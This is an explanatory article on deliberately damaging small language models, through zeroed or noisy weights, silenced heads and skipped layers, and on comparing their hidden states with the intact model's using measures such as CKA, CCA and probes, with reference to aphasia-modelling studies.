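# How lesions change the internal representations of small language models

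## What is a lesion in a small language model, and why look inside afterwards?

A language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. A lesion is damage that a researcher deliberately does to such a network after training. The researcher sets some of the weights, the numbers learned in training, to zero, replaces them with noise, or disables a whole part of the network, and does not retrain the model afterwards. The word comes from neurology, where clinicians have long inferred what a brain region does from what patients can no longer do after a stroke destroys it. Unlike a clinician, a researcher working with a network can choose the site and size of the damage, repeat or undo it, and inspect every internal value before and after.

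The researcher runs the same text through the intact model and the lesioned one and compares their intermediate computations. Much of this work uses small models, meaning those with up to about 3 billion parameters ("parameter" here means a weight).

### The parts that a lesion can hit

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of one or two thousand numbers in a model with a billion parameters. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 3.2-1B has 16 layers and Google's Gemma 3-1B has 26. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

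Each layer computes an update and adds it to the hidden state: hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ), where hₗ is the hidden state that enters layer l and fₗ is everything the layer computes. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

The update has two parts. The first is attention, the only part of a standard transformer that moves information from one token to another. It multiplies each hidden state by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Multiplying the current token's query with the key of each token up to that point gives scores, which are converted into weights that add up to one. Attention uses these weights to average the values, and the output matrix maps the result back into the residual stream. A layer does this several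 times in parallel, in units called heads; Llama 3.2-1B has 32 per layer. For "are" to be more probable than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", attention has to carry information about "keys" to the position of "cabinet".

The feed-forward block comes second and processes each token separately. In current models it is gated and computes Down · (σ(Gate · x) ⊙ (Up · x)), where x is the hidden state, σ is a simple nonlinear function and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The up matrix maps the hidden state to more dimensions, the gate matrix determines how much of each dimension passes, and the down matrix maps the result back to the residual stream. Each layer therefore has seven matrices (query, key, value, output, gate, up, down), and a lesion can be in any of them.

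### Ways of doing the damage

The simplest lesion sets weights to zero. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) did this to one matrix of one layer at a time in five models of about 1 billion parameters. They replaced the matrix W with W̃ = W ⊙ M, where ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication and M is a random mask whose entries are 0 with probability s and 1 otherwise. The severity s is the expected fraction of weights removed, and they used values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Dropout, a training technique that also zeroes values at random, multiplies the remaining values by 1/(1 − s) to preserve the average output. Roll and colleagues left the remaining weights unchanged, so a lesion of severity 0.5 distorts the matrix's output and also halves it on average. Zeroing the whole query matrix makes all attention scores equal, so each head takes a plain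 average over the tokens it can attend to, whereas zeroing the whole value matrix makes attention in that layer add nothing.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, and the results might depend on it. In a side check on Gemma 3-1B, the same team filled the masked positions with the mean of the matrix instead, and the model behaved much as it had with zeros. I would not rely heavily on this check, because the weights of a matrix scatter around zero and their mean is tiny. The replacement values had 0.2 per cent of the norm (the overall size) of the weights they replaced.

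The two lesions are nearly the same. Means taken by row or by column differ from zero slightly more, at 2.5 and 4.9 per cent, and text generated with them drifted further from the zeroed model's.

Noise lesions keep a model's weights in place but distort their values. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added noise to LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about pictures and has a language part of 13 billion parameters. In one layer at a time, they multiplied each chosen weight by 1 + ε, where ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. This is enough noise to change the sign of about 18 per cent of the affected weights at the low end of that range and about 31 per cent at the high end. Unlike a matrix full of zeros, which adds nothing to the residual stream,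 a noisy matrix still adds something large and partly irrelevant.

Re-initialising a component replaces its weights with random numbers like those it had before training. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) drew the new weights using the Xavier rule, a common way to set starting weights for training. For a matrix with m inputs and n outputs, the rule draws weights uniformly between −a and a, where a = √(6/(m + n)). The team also tried zeroing the component's output.

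Their study of aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury, is a useful example of the whole procedure. It covers two classic forms: Broca's aphasia, with halting and ungrammatical speech, and Wernicke's aphasia, with fluent speech that makes little sense. The team used two related models, OLMo and OLMoE. In OLMoE, each layer's feed-forward block consists of 64 smaller blocks, called experts, and a router picks 8 of them for each token. OLMoE is small only in the sense that it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on any one token. To choose which components to damage, the team trained copies of each model further on transcripts from patients of each type, and ranked the components by gradient times weight, summed over that training. They then lesioned the top 0.5 to 2 per cent, at most about 20 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, and tested the model on the text-only items of a clinical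 language test scored from 0 to 100.

Each targeted lesion was paired with a control, a lesion of the same size at a random site. Both kinds lowered scores, but the targeted lesions lowered them more. The control shows whether the choice of components mattered or only the amount of damage. The intact models scored about 94, barely above the test's aphasia cutoff of 93.8, so how far a score fell is more informative than whether it crossed the cutoff.

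The remaining two kinds leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs. Silencing an attention head means setting its result to zero just before the output matrix. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) covers 11 models from 0.8 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers looked for sets of heads that, when silenced together, made a model's retelling of Cinderella resemble aphasic speech, as judged by a classifier. They tested each head alone, added heads in order of score until the classifier's probability for the target passed 0.5, and then removed every head that wasn't needed. In Llama-2-13B-chat, silencing 101 heads reduced a fluent story to fragments.

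Skipping a layer means passing its input unchanged to the next layer, so that hₗ₊₁ = hₗ. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, did this in Qwen3.5-0.8B, where 6 of the 24 layers use ordinary attention and 18 use linear attention, a substitute that needs less computation. One of their random controls shows how much the damage can depend on a single layer. In each of five trials, they skipped six random layers and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Perplexity rose from 7.6 in the intact model to 204,370 in the trial that skipped the first layer, and to an average of 350 in the other four.

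### Why small models, and at what price

The number of lesions in such a sweep grows quickly. Roll and colleagues' main experiment used 2,528. Borobia and colleagues ran 84 conditions on the half-billion-parameter Falcon-H1-0.5B, which included removing each component in each of its 36 layers. They chose models below 1 billion parameters so that they could run all the experiments on a single graphics processor. With a much larger model, they would have had to guess which sites were worth trying.

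Small models also break more easily. *Too Big to Fail* (Li, 2024) found that larger versions of GPT-2 need a disproportionately larger share of their heads masked before they degrade as much as the smaller versions. When Roll and colleagues moved up to a model with 7 billion parameters, lesions to a single layer produced no symptoms their test could detect, so they had to damage several layers at once. Yang and colleagues produced most kinds of naming error by damaging a single layer of a 13-billion-parameter model, but they used the heavy noise described above and a different task. The kind of lesion therefore probably matters as well as the size of the model.

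The drawback of studying small models is that the results may not generalize. If larger models have more spare capacity, a component that looks indispensable at 1 billion parameters may have a substitute at 70 billion, and a map of the small model would then be misleading about the large one. Borobia and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses to test at larger scale, which seems right for most results from models this small.

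### From 40 words to a billion parameters

Lesioning is older than the small language models it is now used on. Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, damaged a network that mapped the spelling of a word to its meaning, which Olivia Guest counts among the earliest applications of the technique. They were studying deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient may see RIVER and say "ocean". Their network was trained on 40 words of three or four letters and had about 3,300 connections. It had 28 units for letters, 40 intermediate units and 68 for features of meaning, plus 60 "clean-up" units that moved a roughly correct meaning towards an exact one. They removed units, removed connections or added noise to the weights, which are most of the methods used today. After damage, CAT could come out as "dog", "cot" or "rat".

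Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, then tested which features of the design produced the mixture of errors. They varied the architecture, the training procedure and the word set, and the mixture persisted through nearly all of these changes. In a network also trained on abstract words, damage to the direct route from letters to meaning impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to the clean-up route had the opposite effect.

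Those networks were built to model one disorder. Researchers applied the idea to general language models much later. Li, Knopman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-D*, deliberately degraded a language model to induce the language anomalies of dementia. Wang and Li (2025), in *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, studied aphasia in a 32-layer Chinese model, well above the small range. They lesioned layers, heads and the most influential 1 per cent of the weights in each of 224 matrices, and sorted the results by how closely the model's picture descriptions matched those of patients. Their own data show a weakness of such matching, because some lesions they matched to global aphasia, the most severe type, made the model print random symbols.

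Four larger studies followed in 2026, and they disagree about how closely lesioned models resemble patients. Wang and colleagues reported clinically recognisable deficits. For 79.5 per cent of 278 patients, Yang and colleagues found a lesion that reproduced the patient's whole profile of naming errors, though they had 4,000 settings to search. Roll and colleagues scored patients and lesioned models on the same list of symptoms and found the two largely unlike. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* uses a classifier with a separate class for machine gibberish, because human experts had classified the output of earlier methods as gibberish. All four studies base their main argument on the text the models produce.

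### Why the output is not enough

Looking inside a lesioned network can reveal differences that its accuracy doesn't show. Plaut and Shallice describe two lesions to Hinton and Shallice's network that left it with similar accuracy. Removing every connection from the meaning units to the clean-up units left it getting 40 per cent of the words right, and removing 30 per cent of the connections leading out of the letter units left it getting 35 per cent right. They differed in the pattern over the meaning units on trials where the network gave no answer. After the first lesion, that pattern was closest to the correct category on 91.7 per cent of these trials (chance is 20) and to the correct word within the category on 87.5 per cent (chance is 12.5). After the second, the figures were 48.3 and 49.0 per cent. On these trials, most of the meaning was still there after the first lesion but failed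 to produce a response, whereas a good deal of it was gone after the second.

The errors also don't show where the damage is. Hinton and Shallice produced the error pattern of deep dyslexia by lesioning almost any part of their network. Something similar holds in billion-parameter models. Roll and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a lesion's symptoms whether the lesion was in attention or in the feed-forward block. On a model it had not seen, the classifier was right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

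Conversely, a lesion can alter the hidden states but barely affect the output. In Roll and colleagues' models, lesions beyond about 70 per cent of the depth had almost no effect on symptoms, though some wiped out an entire matrix. The way models produce text may partly explain this. Roll and colleagues used greedy decoding, which outputs only the highest-scoring token at each step, so a hidden state can change a lot without changing the text as long as the same token scores highest. Most current models also rescale the last hidden state to a standard length before scoring, so a change in its length alone has no effect.

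Coarse scores also hide differences between badly damaged models, because accuracy on multiple-choice questions stops falling once a model is reduced to guessing. Borobia and colleagues' Qwen model averaged 0.48 over five benchmarks when intact, 0.20 without its linear-attention layers and 0.21 without its ordinary attention layers. Yet its perplexity was 268,337 without the linear-attention layers and 625 without the ordinary ones.

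The researcher first gives the intact and lesioned models identical text, since their hidden states would differ anyway if each model went on from its own output. This produces two sets of vectors for the same tokens at every layer, which the researcher can compare geometrically or probe for content. Geometric comparison treats each set as a cloud of points and measures how far the points have moved, whether they keep the same arrangement relative to one another (scored from 0 to 1 by centered kernel alignment, or CKA), and how many dimensions the cloud still fills (its effective rank). A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property, such as part of speech, from hidden states. It serves much the same purpose as the distance to the correct category did for the 1991 network. A frozen probe, trained on the intact model and applied unchanged to the lesioned one, tests whether the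 property is still where it was. A refitted probe, trained afresh on the lesioned model's states, tests whether a simple classifier can find the property there in any form.

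## Where in the network can a lesion change the hidden states?

When an intact model and a lesioned copy read the same text, the lesion can change hidden states only from the damaged block onwards. This follows from the architecture and doesn't need to be measured. The architecture also implies some less obvious facts, such as that several lesions with different names are the same lesion.

### Giving both models the same tokens

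The researcher tokenizes a text once and feeds the same sequence, including any start marker, to the intact model and the lesioned one, without having either model generate text. The researcher records every token's hidden state at the same site in both models, usually the residual stream as it leaves each layer, and pairs the vectors by position. For example, the intact model's state for the 40th token after layer 6 is paired with the lesioned model's state for the same token after the same layer. Llama 3.2-1B has 16 layers, so a text of 500 tokens gives 8,000 pairs of vectors, and each vector has 2,048 entries. The researcher also runs a matched random control, which has a lesion of the same size at a random site, to estimate how much change to expect from damage in general.

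When each model writes its own text, a paired comparison no longer isolates the effect of the lesion. Roll and colleagues asked Gemma 3-1B to describe a scene in which a boy is pushing a girl. The intact model began "The girl is looking down at him", and the model without its layer-12 key matrix began "The boy is pushing the girl". The texts differ at the second word, and from there on the comparison also includes the effect of reading "boy" instead of "girl". Differences therefore appear even in the layers before the lesion, which are the same in both models.

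To study generated text, a researcher can feed one model's output to both the intact and the lesioned model. If the intact model wrote the text, the lesioned model never has to continue from its own mistakes, so the comparison leaves out any damage that builds up during generation.

### How the change travels

Write hₗ for the intact model's states entering layer l (for all tokens together, since attention reads several at once), h̃ₗ for the lesioned model's, and δₗ = h̃ₗ − hₗ for the difference. Suppose the lesion is in layer k. The layers before it have the same weights and the same input in both models, so δₗ = 0 for every l up to and including k. In layer k the input is still the same, but the lesion has changed the function from fₖ to f̃ₖ:

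δₖ₊₁ = f̃ₖ(hₖ) − fₖ(hₖ)

After that the functions are the same again and the inputs differ:

δₗ₊₁ = δₗ + [fₗ(hₗ + δₗ) − fₗ(hₗ)]

The final difference is therefore the direct change δₖ₊₁, which the residual stream carries forward, plus the bracketed term for each later layer. This term is the change in an undamaged layer's output when it receives an unfamiliar input.

A toy network with two layers and two-dimensional states shows both parts. Given a state (a, b), layer 1 adds (b, 0) and layer 2 adds (0, max(0, a − b)). The input is (1, 2), and the lesion makes layer 1 add nothing.

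| | Entering layer 1 | Entering layer 2 | Leaving layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Lesioned | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Difference | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−2, −1) |

The −2 is the direct change. The −1 comes from layer 2, which is undamaged but adds 1 in the intact model and 0 in the lesioned one. Someone who compared only the final states might look for damage in layer 2. Later layers can also shrink the difference. If layer 2 added (max(0, 3 − a), 0) instead, it would add nothing in the intact model and the missing 2 in the lesioned one. This would be an extreme case of self-repair.

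The recording site matters within a layer too. In the standard design, the feed-forward block reads the residual stream after attention has written to it. Oskin (2026) writes out this design for a model the size of GPT-2 small in *Through the Looking Glass*. If the researcher records only at the end of each layer, the first change seen after an attention lesion combines the lesion's direct effect with the feed-forward block's response. Recording between the two blocks separates them. In the Pythia models, both blocks read the same input, so a lesion to attention cannot affect a feed-forward block until the next layer.

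Query and key lesions don't change the first token's hidden state at any layer. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever the scores are. If its hidden state does change after one of these lesions, the code has a bug.

### Seven full lesions, three effects

At full severity, several of a layer's seven matrices become interchangeable as lesion targets. For example, the feed-forward block computes Down · (σ(Gate · x) ⊙ (Up · x)). Zeroing the down matrix makes the output zero, and so does zeroing the up matrix, because one factor of the product is then zero.

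Zeroing the gate matrix feeds zeros into the nonlinear function σ, so the result depends on what σ returns at zero. Llama and Qwen models use SiLU, which *Chronicals* (2026), a report on fine-tuning software, defines as the input times its sigmoid. Gemma 3 uses GELU, the input times the cumulative normal distribution at that input. Both functions return 0 when the input is 0, so the block again adds nothing. If the gate function were a plain sigmoid, σ(0) would be 0.5 and half of Up · x would remain.

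In attention, the update for a token is Out · Σⱼ aⱼ(Value · xⱼ), where the weights aⱼ add up to 1 and each head has its own weights. Zeroing the value or output matrix makes the update zero. Zeroing the query or key matrix makes every score zero, so the softmax gives each of the t visible tokens the weight 1/t. The update is then a plain average of the values, passed through the output matrix. It still carries information about which words came before, but attention no longer selects among them.

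The seven lesions therefore reduce to three: no feed-forward output, no attention output, and uniform attention. Roll and colleagues' five models have 90 layers between them, so their 630 full-severity lesions amount to 270 different ones. The equivalence shows in their results for the first 13 layers of Gemma 3-1B, where zeroing all the gate matrices and zeroing all the up matrices gave the same value on every reported measure, including an average response length of 1.0. At 75 per cent severity, the average length was 22.1 for the gate matrices and 40.7 for the up matrices.

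This affects how to interpret some of their findings. They report that query and key lesions produce similar symptoms, as do value and output lesions, and that this grouping mirrors how attention works. At full severity, the grouping follows from the algebra in any model of this design, even an untrained one, so only the partial lesions can provide evidence about what the model learned. The same applies to their observation that the CKA curves for gate and up lesions nearly coincide, since full zeroing would produce this result regardless of the learned weights in the two matrices.

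The reduction to three holds only under certain conditions. The most important is that the model has no bias terms, which are constants added after multiplying by a matrix. The Llama 3.2-1B configuration on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has both bias settings switched off, and these cover all seven matrices according to Hugging Face's *Llama-3.2-3B / configuration_llama.py*. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 has no biases anywhere. A Hugging Face configuration for Gemma 3 has attention biases off, and the gate and up lesions match exactly, as one would expect if the feed-forward block has no biases either.

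| Model | Biases | Gate function | Query-key normalisation | Attention reaches back over | Different full lesions per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | none | SiLU | no | whole text | 3 |
| Gemma 3-1B | none | GELU | yes | 512 tokens in 22 of 26 layers, whole text in 4 | 3 |
| OLMo 2-1B | none | SiLU | yes | whole text | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 | query, key, value | SiLU | no | whole text | 5 |

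The Gemma 3 code in vLLM, a program for running language models, includes query-key normalisation, which rescales each query and key to a standard length before the model compares them. This doesn't change the result, because the rescaling divides by the vector's length plus a tiny constant, so a vector of zeros stays zero. Gemma 3's local windows change only which tokens the uniform average covers, and they make no difference on texts shorter than 512 tokens.

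Qwen2.5 is the exception because its query, key and value projections have biases. With the query matrix zeroed, every token's query equals the query bias, which still matches some keys better than others, so attention is not uniform. With the key matrix zeroed, all keys equal the key bias, but the model rotates each key by an angle that depends on its position, so the scores vary with distance. With the value matrix zeroed, every value equals the value bias, so the block adds the same vector to every token regardless of the attention weights. Zeroing the output matrix makes the block add nothing. The query, key, value and output lesions therefore have four different effects, and the feed-forward lesion has a fifth. Roll and colleagues, who used Qwen2.5 for their checks at 3 and 7 billion parameters, mask only the weights and leave the biases in place. Getting the three-way result in Qwen2.5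 requires zeroing the biases as well.

### What a partial lesion adds

Below full severity, the seven lesions separate again. The mask M keeps each weight with probability 1 − s, so the damaged matrix splits into two parts:

W̃ = (1 − s)W + N, with N = W ⊙ (M − (1 − s))

The first part is the original matrix, uniformly weakened. Each entry of the second part has a mean of zero over all possible masks and a variance of s(1 − s)Wᵢⱼ². For example, a single row of weights (3, 1) with the input (1, 1) gives 4. At severity 0.5, the four equally likely masks give 4, 3, 1 and 0. Their average is 2, half the original output, and the deviations from it are +2, +1, −1 and −2.

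If the products of weights and inputs behave roughly like independent random numbers, then at severity s the weakened part is 1 − s times the size of the original output, and the noise is √(s(1 − s)) times that size. At severity 0.75 these factors are 0.25 and 0.43, so most of the output is noise. At severity 1 both are zero. The total change from the intact output is √s times its size, so a lesion of severity 0.25 already changes the output half as much as removing the matrix completely. In a trained matrix, the products tend to reinforce one another for inputs the matrix has learned to respond to, which makes the noise relatively smaller.

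Calling N "noise" is slightly misleading, because once the researcher has drawn a mask, the same wrong matrix acts on every token. Averaging over a longer text therefore does not remove its effect, but averaging over several masks does. Roll and colleagues used one mask per condition in their main experiment and checked how much the choice of mask mattered on Gemma 3-1B, using five masks at severity 0.75. On simple features of the generated text, such as length and repetition, key lesions differed from feed-forward lesions by 2.51 on average, while two masks on the same matrix differed by 2.42. In a smaller test that used three masks and compared symptoms, the gap was clearer, at 0.173 between components and 0.135 between masks. A researcher who compares hidden states using a single partial mask can easily mistake a property of the mask for a property of the component.

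Weakening the value, output, up or down matrix scales down the block's output. Weakening the query or key matrix scales down the attention scores, which spreads attention more evenly across tokens. For example, two tokens with scores of 4 and 0 get attention weights of 0.98 and 0.02, and multiplying the scores by 0.25 changes the weights to 0.73 and 0.27.

Weakening the gate matrix can let through signals that the intact gate almost blocked, as well as reducing those it normally passes. For example, SiLU turns an input of −4 into −0.07, which nearly closes that dimension, but if the lesion shrinks the input to −1, the output becomes −0.27. This may be part of the reason gate and up lesions have different effects at partial severity.

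Normalisation can cancel the weakening altogether. *LLaMA* (2023) describes a design that normalises the input of each block, whereas OLMo 2 normalises the output, which restores a block output that is uniformly four times too small to its usual length. Query-key normalisation does the same for queries and keys. In OLMo 2, the factor 1 − s therefore has practically no effect for six of the seven matrices, all except the gate, and only N does any damage. Roll and colleagues' decision not to rescale the surviving weights matters in Llama but makes almost no difference for those six. Because a severity of 0.75 does different damage in different models, I would compare partial lesions across model families only with caution.

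### Finding a control of the same size

Any sizeable lesion changes hidden states, so a change alone doesn't show that the chosen component was special. To test this, researchers make several matched random lesions as controls, run each lesioned model on the same tokens, and check whether the targeted lesion's effect falls outside the range of the controls' effects.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared targeted lesions with random ones in seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they found the 1 per cent of units (single entries of the hidden state at a given layer) whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Zeroing those units lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 points for a random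 1 per cent, so the choice of units accounted for about 6 points of the drop. The effect varied a great deal between models, and in DeepSeek-LLM-7B the targeted lesion lowered accuracy by only 0.76 points.

A control lesion of "the same size" is harder to define when the lesion is a whole matrix. In the first 13 layers of Gemma 3-1B, the key matrices hold 3.8 million weights and the gate matrices 103.5 million, so each needs its own control. Roll and colleagues made these controls by zeroing equal numbers of weights at random. Whether a lesion's effect differs from its control's can depend on the measure. Removing the key matrices cut the average response length from 27.4 to 2.9, while the random control left it at 27.3. The difference was much smaller when a second language model scored the responses for ten symptoms. At least one symptom appeared in 20 per cent of the intact model's responses,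 20 per cent after the targeted lesion and 17 per cent after the random one.

Matching the number of zeroed weights also doesn't control for how concentrated they are. The targeted lesion removes 13 entire matrices, while the same number of zeros scattered over the network leaves every matrix partly working. A stricter control would zero whole matrices of the same size elsewhere. The up matrix in the same layer can't serve as the control for a gate matrix at full severity, because zeroing either one has the same effect.

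A control lesion also needs to match the targeted lesion in depth, because a lesion in the second of 16 layers leaves 14 later layers to respond to it, while a lesion in the 14th leaves only two. When Borobia and colleagues skipped 18 random layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, perplexity averaged 1.7 million, compared with 268,337 when they skipped the 18 linear-attention layers, although benchmark accuracy was almost the same (0.199 and 0.202). They also compared skipping the six ordinary attention layers with skipping six random layers. The targeted lesion never includes the first layer, which uses linear attention, but a random draw of six layers out of 24 includes it one time in four. Drawing the control from the same depths would remove that difference.

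Researchers can also match lesions by their effect on the hidden states instead of by the number of weights. Roll and colleagues paired feed-forward lesions with attention lesions in the same layer that moved the last token's final hidden state by nearly the same amount on the same 20 prompts (within about 1 per cent in the typical pair). The symptoms still differed. This matching controls for how far the final state moved, but not for the direction it moved or for what happened in the layers between the lesion and that state.

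### Why zero is not a neutral value

The most serious objection to zeroing is that it does more than remove information. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives an example, credited to the researcher Neel Nanda, of an attention head that adds 100 to the residual stream whatever the input is. The head carries no information, but zeroing it could harm the model badly because later layers learned their weights with that 100 in place. Much of what real layers add is also routine. In his GPT-2-sized model, Oskin found that three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the state it received, applied whatever word comes next.

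Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of replacing a component's output. Deletion is the loss of what the component computed about the particular input. Spoofing is the harm done when the replacement value makes later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or unlike anything in training. To estimate the split, Li and Janson searched for the constant output that harmed the model least. Any constant deletes all the information about the input, so any extra harm from using zero must be spoofing. On a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences with the right name, the best constant did only 11.1 per cent as much harm as zero for the median component. By this estimate, nearly nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance came from the choice of zero.

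Borobia and colleagues' perplexities support the same conclusion. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is 262,144 for Gemma 3, one of the largest vocabularies. A perplexity of 1.7 million is far higher, so missing information alone can't explain it. The damaged model must be giving high probability to wrong tokens.

Mean replacement is the usual remedy. The researcher runs the intact model on reference text, averages the component's output, and writes that average, f̄, in place of the real output. In terms of the direct change, zeroing gives

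δ = −f(h) = −f̄ − (f(h) − f̄)

and mean replacement gives only the second part, −(f(h) − f̄). The displacement −f̄, which zeroing applies to every token alike, is gone. What remains is the loss of whatever varied from token to token. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, this also means that mean replacement keeps any function that is constant across the reference text, so the choice of text decides part of the result.

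The effect of the replacement value varies from case to case. In Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared zeroing with mean replacement on the five heads that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems. Zeroing them lowered the score by 40.6 points and mean replacement by 36.3, while zeroing five random heads lowered it by 6.0. By contrast, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) had to keep more components when the rest were zeroed than when they were set to their means. Since there is no way to know in advance which case applies, it makes sense to run both methods and treat a large disagreement as a sign of spoofing.

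I disagree with Roll and colleagues that their check with mean-filled matrices partly answers the objection. They averaged the weights, but the objection is about outputs, so the later layers still received almost the same unfamiliar states. They also describe their lesions as a stress test that doesn't show a component's normal function, which seems more accurate.

Mean replacement doesn't guarantee familiar states either. Li and Janson's best constant did a third as much harm as the mean. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a geometric argument to show how replacing part of a state can produce an unnatural state even when every part is ordinary. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of its rightmost point with the second coordinate of its top point gives a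 point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues studied methods that copy activations between runs, but replacing one component and leaving the others alone can cause the same problem.

An unfamiliar hidden state can be harmless. If the change δ lies in a direction that the next matrix multiplies to zero, that matrix's output stays the same. The change can do harm when it activates a pathway that normal text never uses. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in pretrained models to know which interventions depended on them, then tried to detect them from how far the altered state lay from natural ones. On one task, detection was worse than chance in every model. A test of activity further downstream did much better where the pathway showed up as unusual activity in individual units. For lesions too, how unusual a hidden state looks at the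 damaged site is a poor guide to what the later layers will do with it.

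## How is the distance between intact and lesioned hidden states measured?

Running the intact and lesioned models on the same text produces two tables of numbers for each layer. X holds the intact model's hidden states and Y holds the lesioned model's, with a row for each of n tokens and a column for each of d coordinates. Row i belongs to the same token in both. To compare thousands of rows, the researcher has to reduce them to a score, and the same lesion can look harmless or severe depending on which score is used.

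### Direct distances

The relative Euclidean distance is

‖Y − X‖ / ‖X‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It is 0 only if the two tables are identical, and 1 if the lesion sets every state to zero. Any shift, stretch or rotation of the states changes it.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of a token's two states x and y:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine similarity between the intact and lesioned hidden states is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Researchers usually average it over tokens. It ignores the states' lengths, which is reasonable at the last layer, where most models rescale the state anyway. Length matters in earlier layers, because the same update from a later layer changes the direction of a shorter state more.

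Both measures work only if each coordinate, say coordinate 17, means the same thing in both models. Here it does, because the lesioned model is a copy of the intact one and its undamaged matrices still read from and write to the same directions. Separately trained networks don't share coordinates in this way. Reordering a network's neurons, together with the weights attached to them, leaves its output unchanged, so coordinate 17 in one network may correspond to coordinate 803 in another, or to a mixture of many coordinates.

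Researchers developed most similarity measures to compare separately trained networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues for this reason that a good measure should ignore rotations, a term it uses to include reorderings and reflections. This argument fails for lesions because the later layers have fixed weights, so a rotated state is the wrong input for them. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case. A measure that ignores reordering, when applied to output probabilities, counts two models as equivalent even if each is certain of a different answer.

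### Measures that compare the arrangement of the states

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. The researcher computes the distance or similarity between every pair of tokens within the intact model, does the same within the lesioned model, and correlates the two lists:

RSA = corr(v(S_X), v(S_Y)),

where S_X and S_Y are the n × n tables of pairwise values and v lists the entries below the diagonal. What RSA ignores depends on the pairwise measure. With Euclidean distances and an ordinary correlation, it ignores rotations, a shift of all states by the same vector, and uniform rescaling.

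Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the intact coordinates and a weighted sum of the lesioned ones that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yw′), over all weights w and w′

CCA then repeats the search for sums uncorrelated with those already found, which gives ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on, and averages the correlations to get a score. CCA ignores every invertible linear transformation, so a lesion could stretch one direction a thousandfold without changing the score. Two variants reduce the influence of unimportant directions. SVCCA discards directions with little variance before running CCA, and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the original states. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with CCA's full invariance gives all full-rank tables the same score when there are at least as many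 coordinates as tokens. With 500 tokens and the 2,048 coordinates of Llama 3.2-1B, plain CCA would report perfect similarity for almost any two sets of hidden states.

Procrustes distance rotates one set of states onto the other as closely as possible and measures what is left:

d² = min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗,

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q, and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It can never exceed the direct distance ‖Y − X‖, because not rotating at all is one of the options. The gap between the two distances therefore shows how much of the change a rotation could undo. Many researchers first subtract the column means and divide each table by its norm, and the distance then also ignores shifts and uniform rescaling.

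Linear CKA, the most widely used of these scores, also starts by subtracting the column means. It is then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

CKA equals the cosine similarity between two n × n tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the dot products between all pairs of tokens within each model. It does not change when either model's hidden states are rotated, uniformly rescaled or shifted.

CKA centres the columns, so it misses any shift that zeroing a component applies equally to every token. This is a serious drawback for studying lesions. For the attention head that always adds 100, CKA right after the lesion would be 1, even if the missing 100 severely disrupted the later layers.

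### A worked example

Suppose four tokens have the intact states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a lesion erases the second coordinate. The lesioned states are then (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0). Let the intact states be the rows of X and the lesioned states the rows of Y. All column means are zero, so neither matrix needs centering. XᵀX is diagonal with entries 2 and 2, so its norm is √8. YᵀY and YᵀX are both diagonal with entries 2 and 0, so each has a norm of 2. CKA is the squared norm of YᵀX divided by the product of the other two norms, which gives 4 / (√8 · 2) = 0.707.

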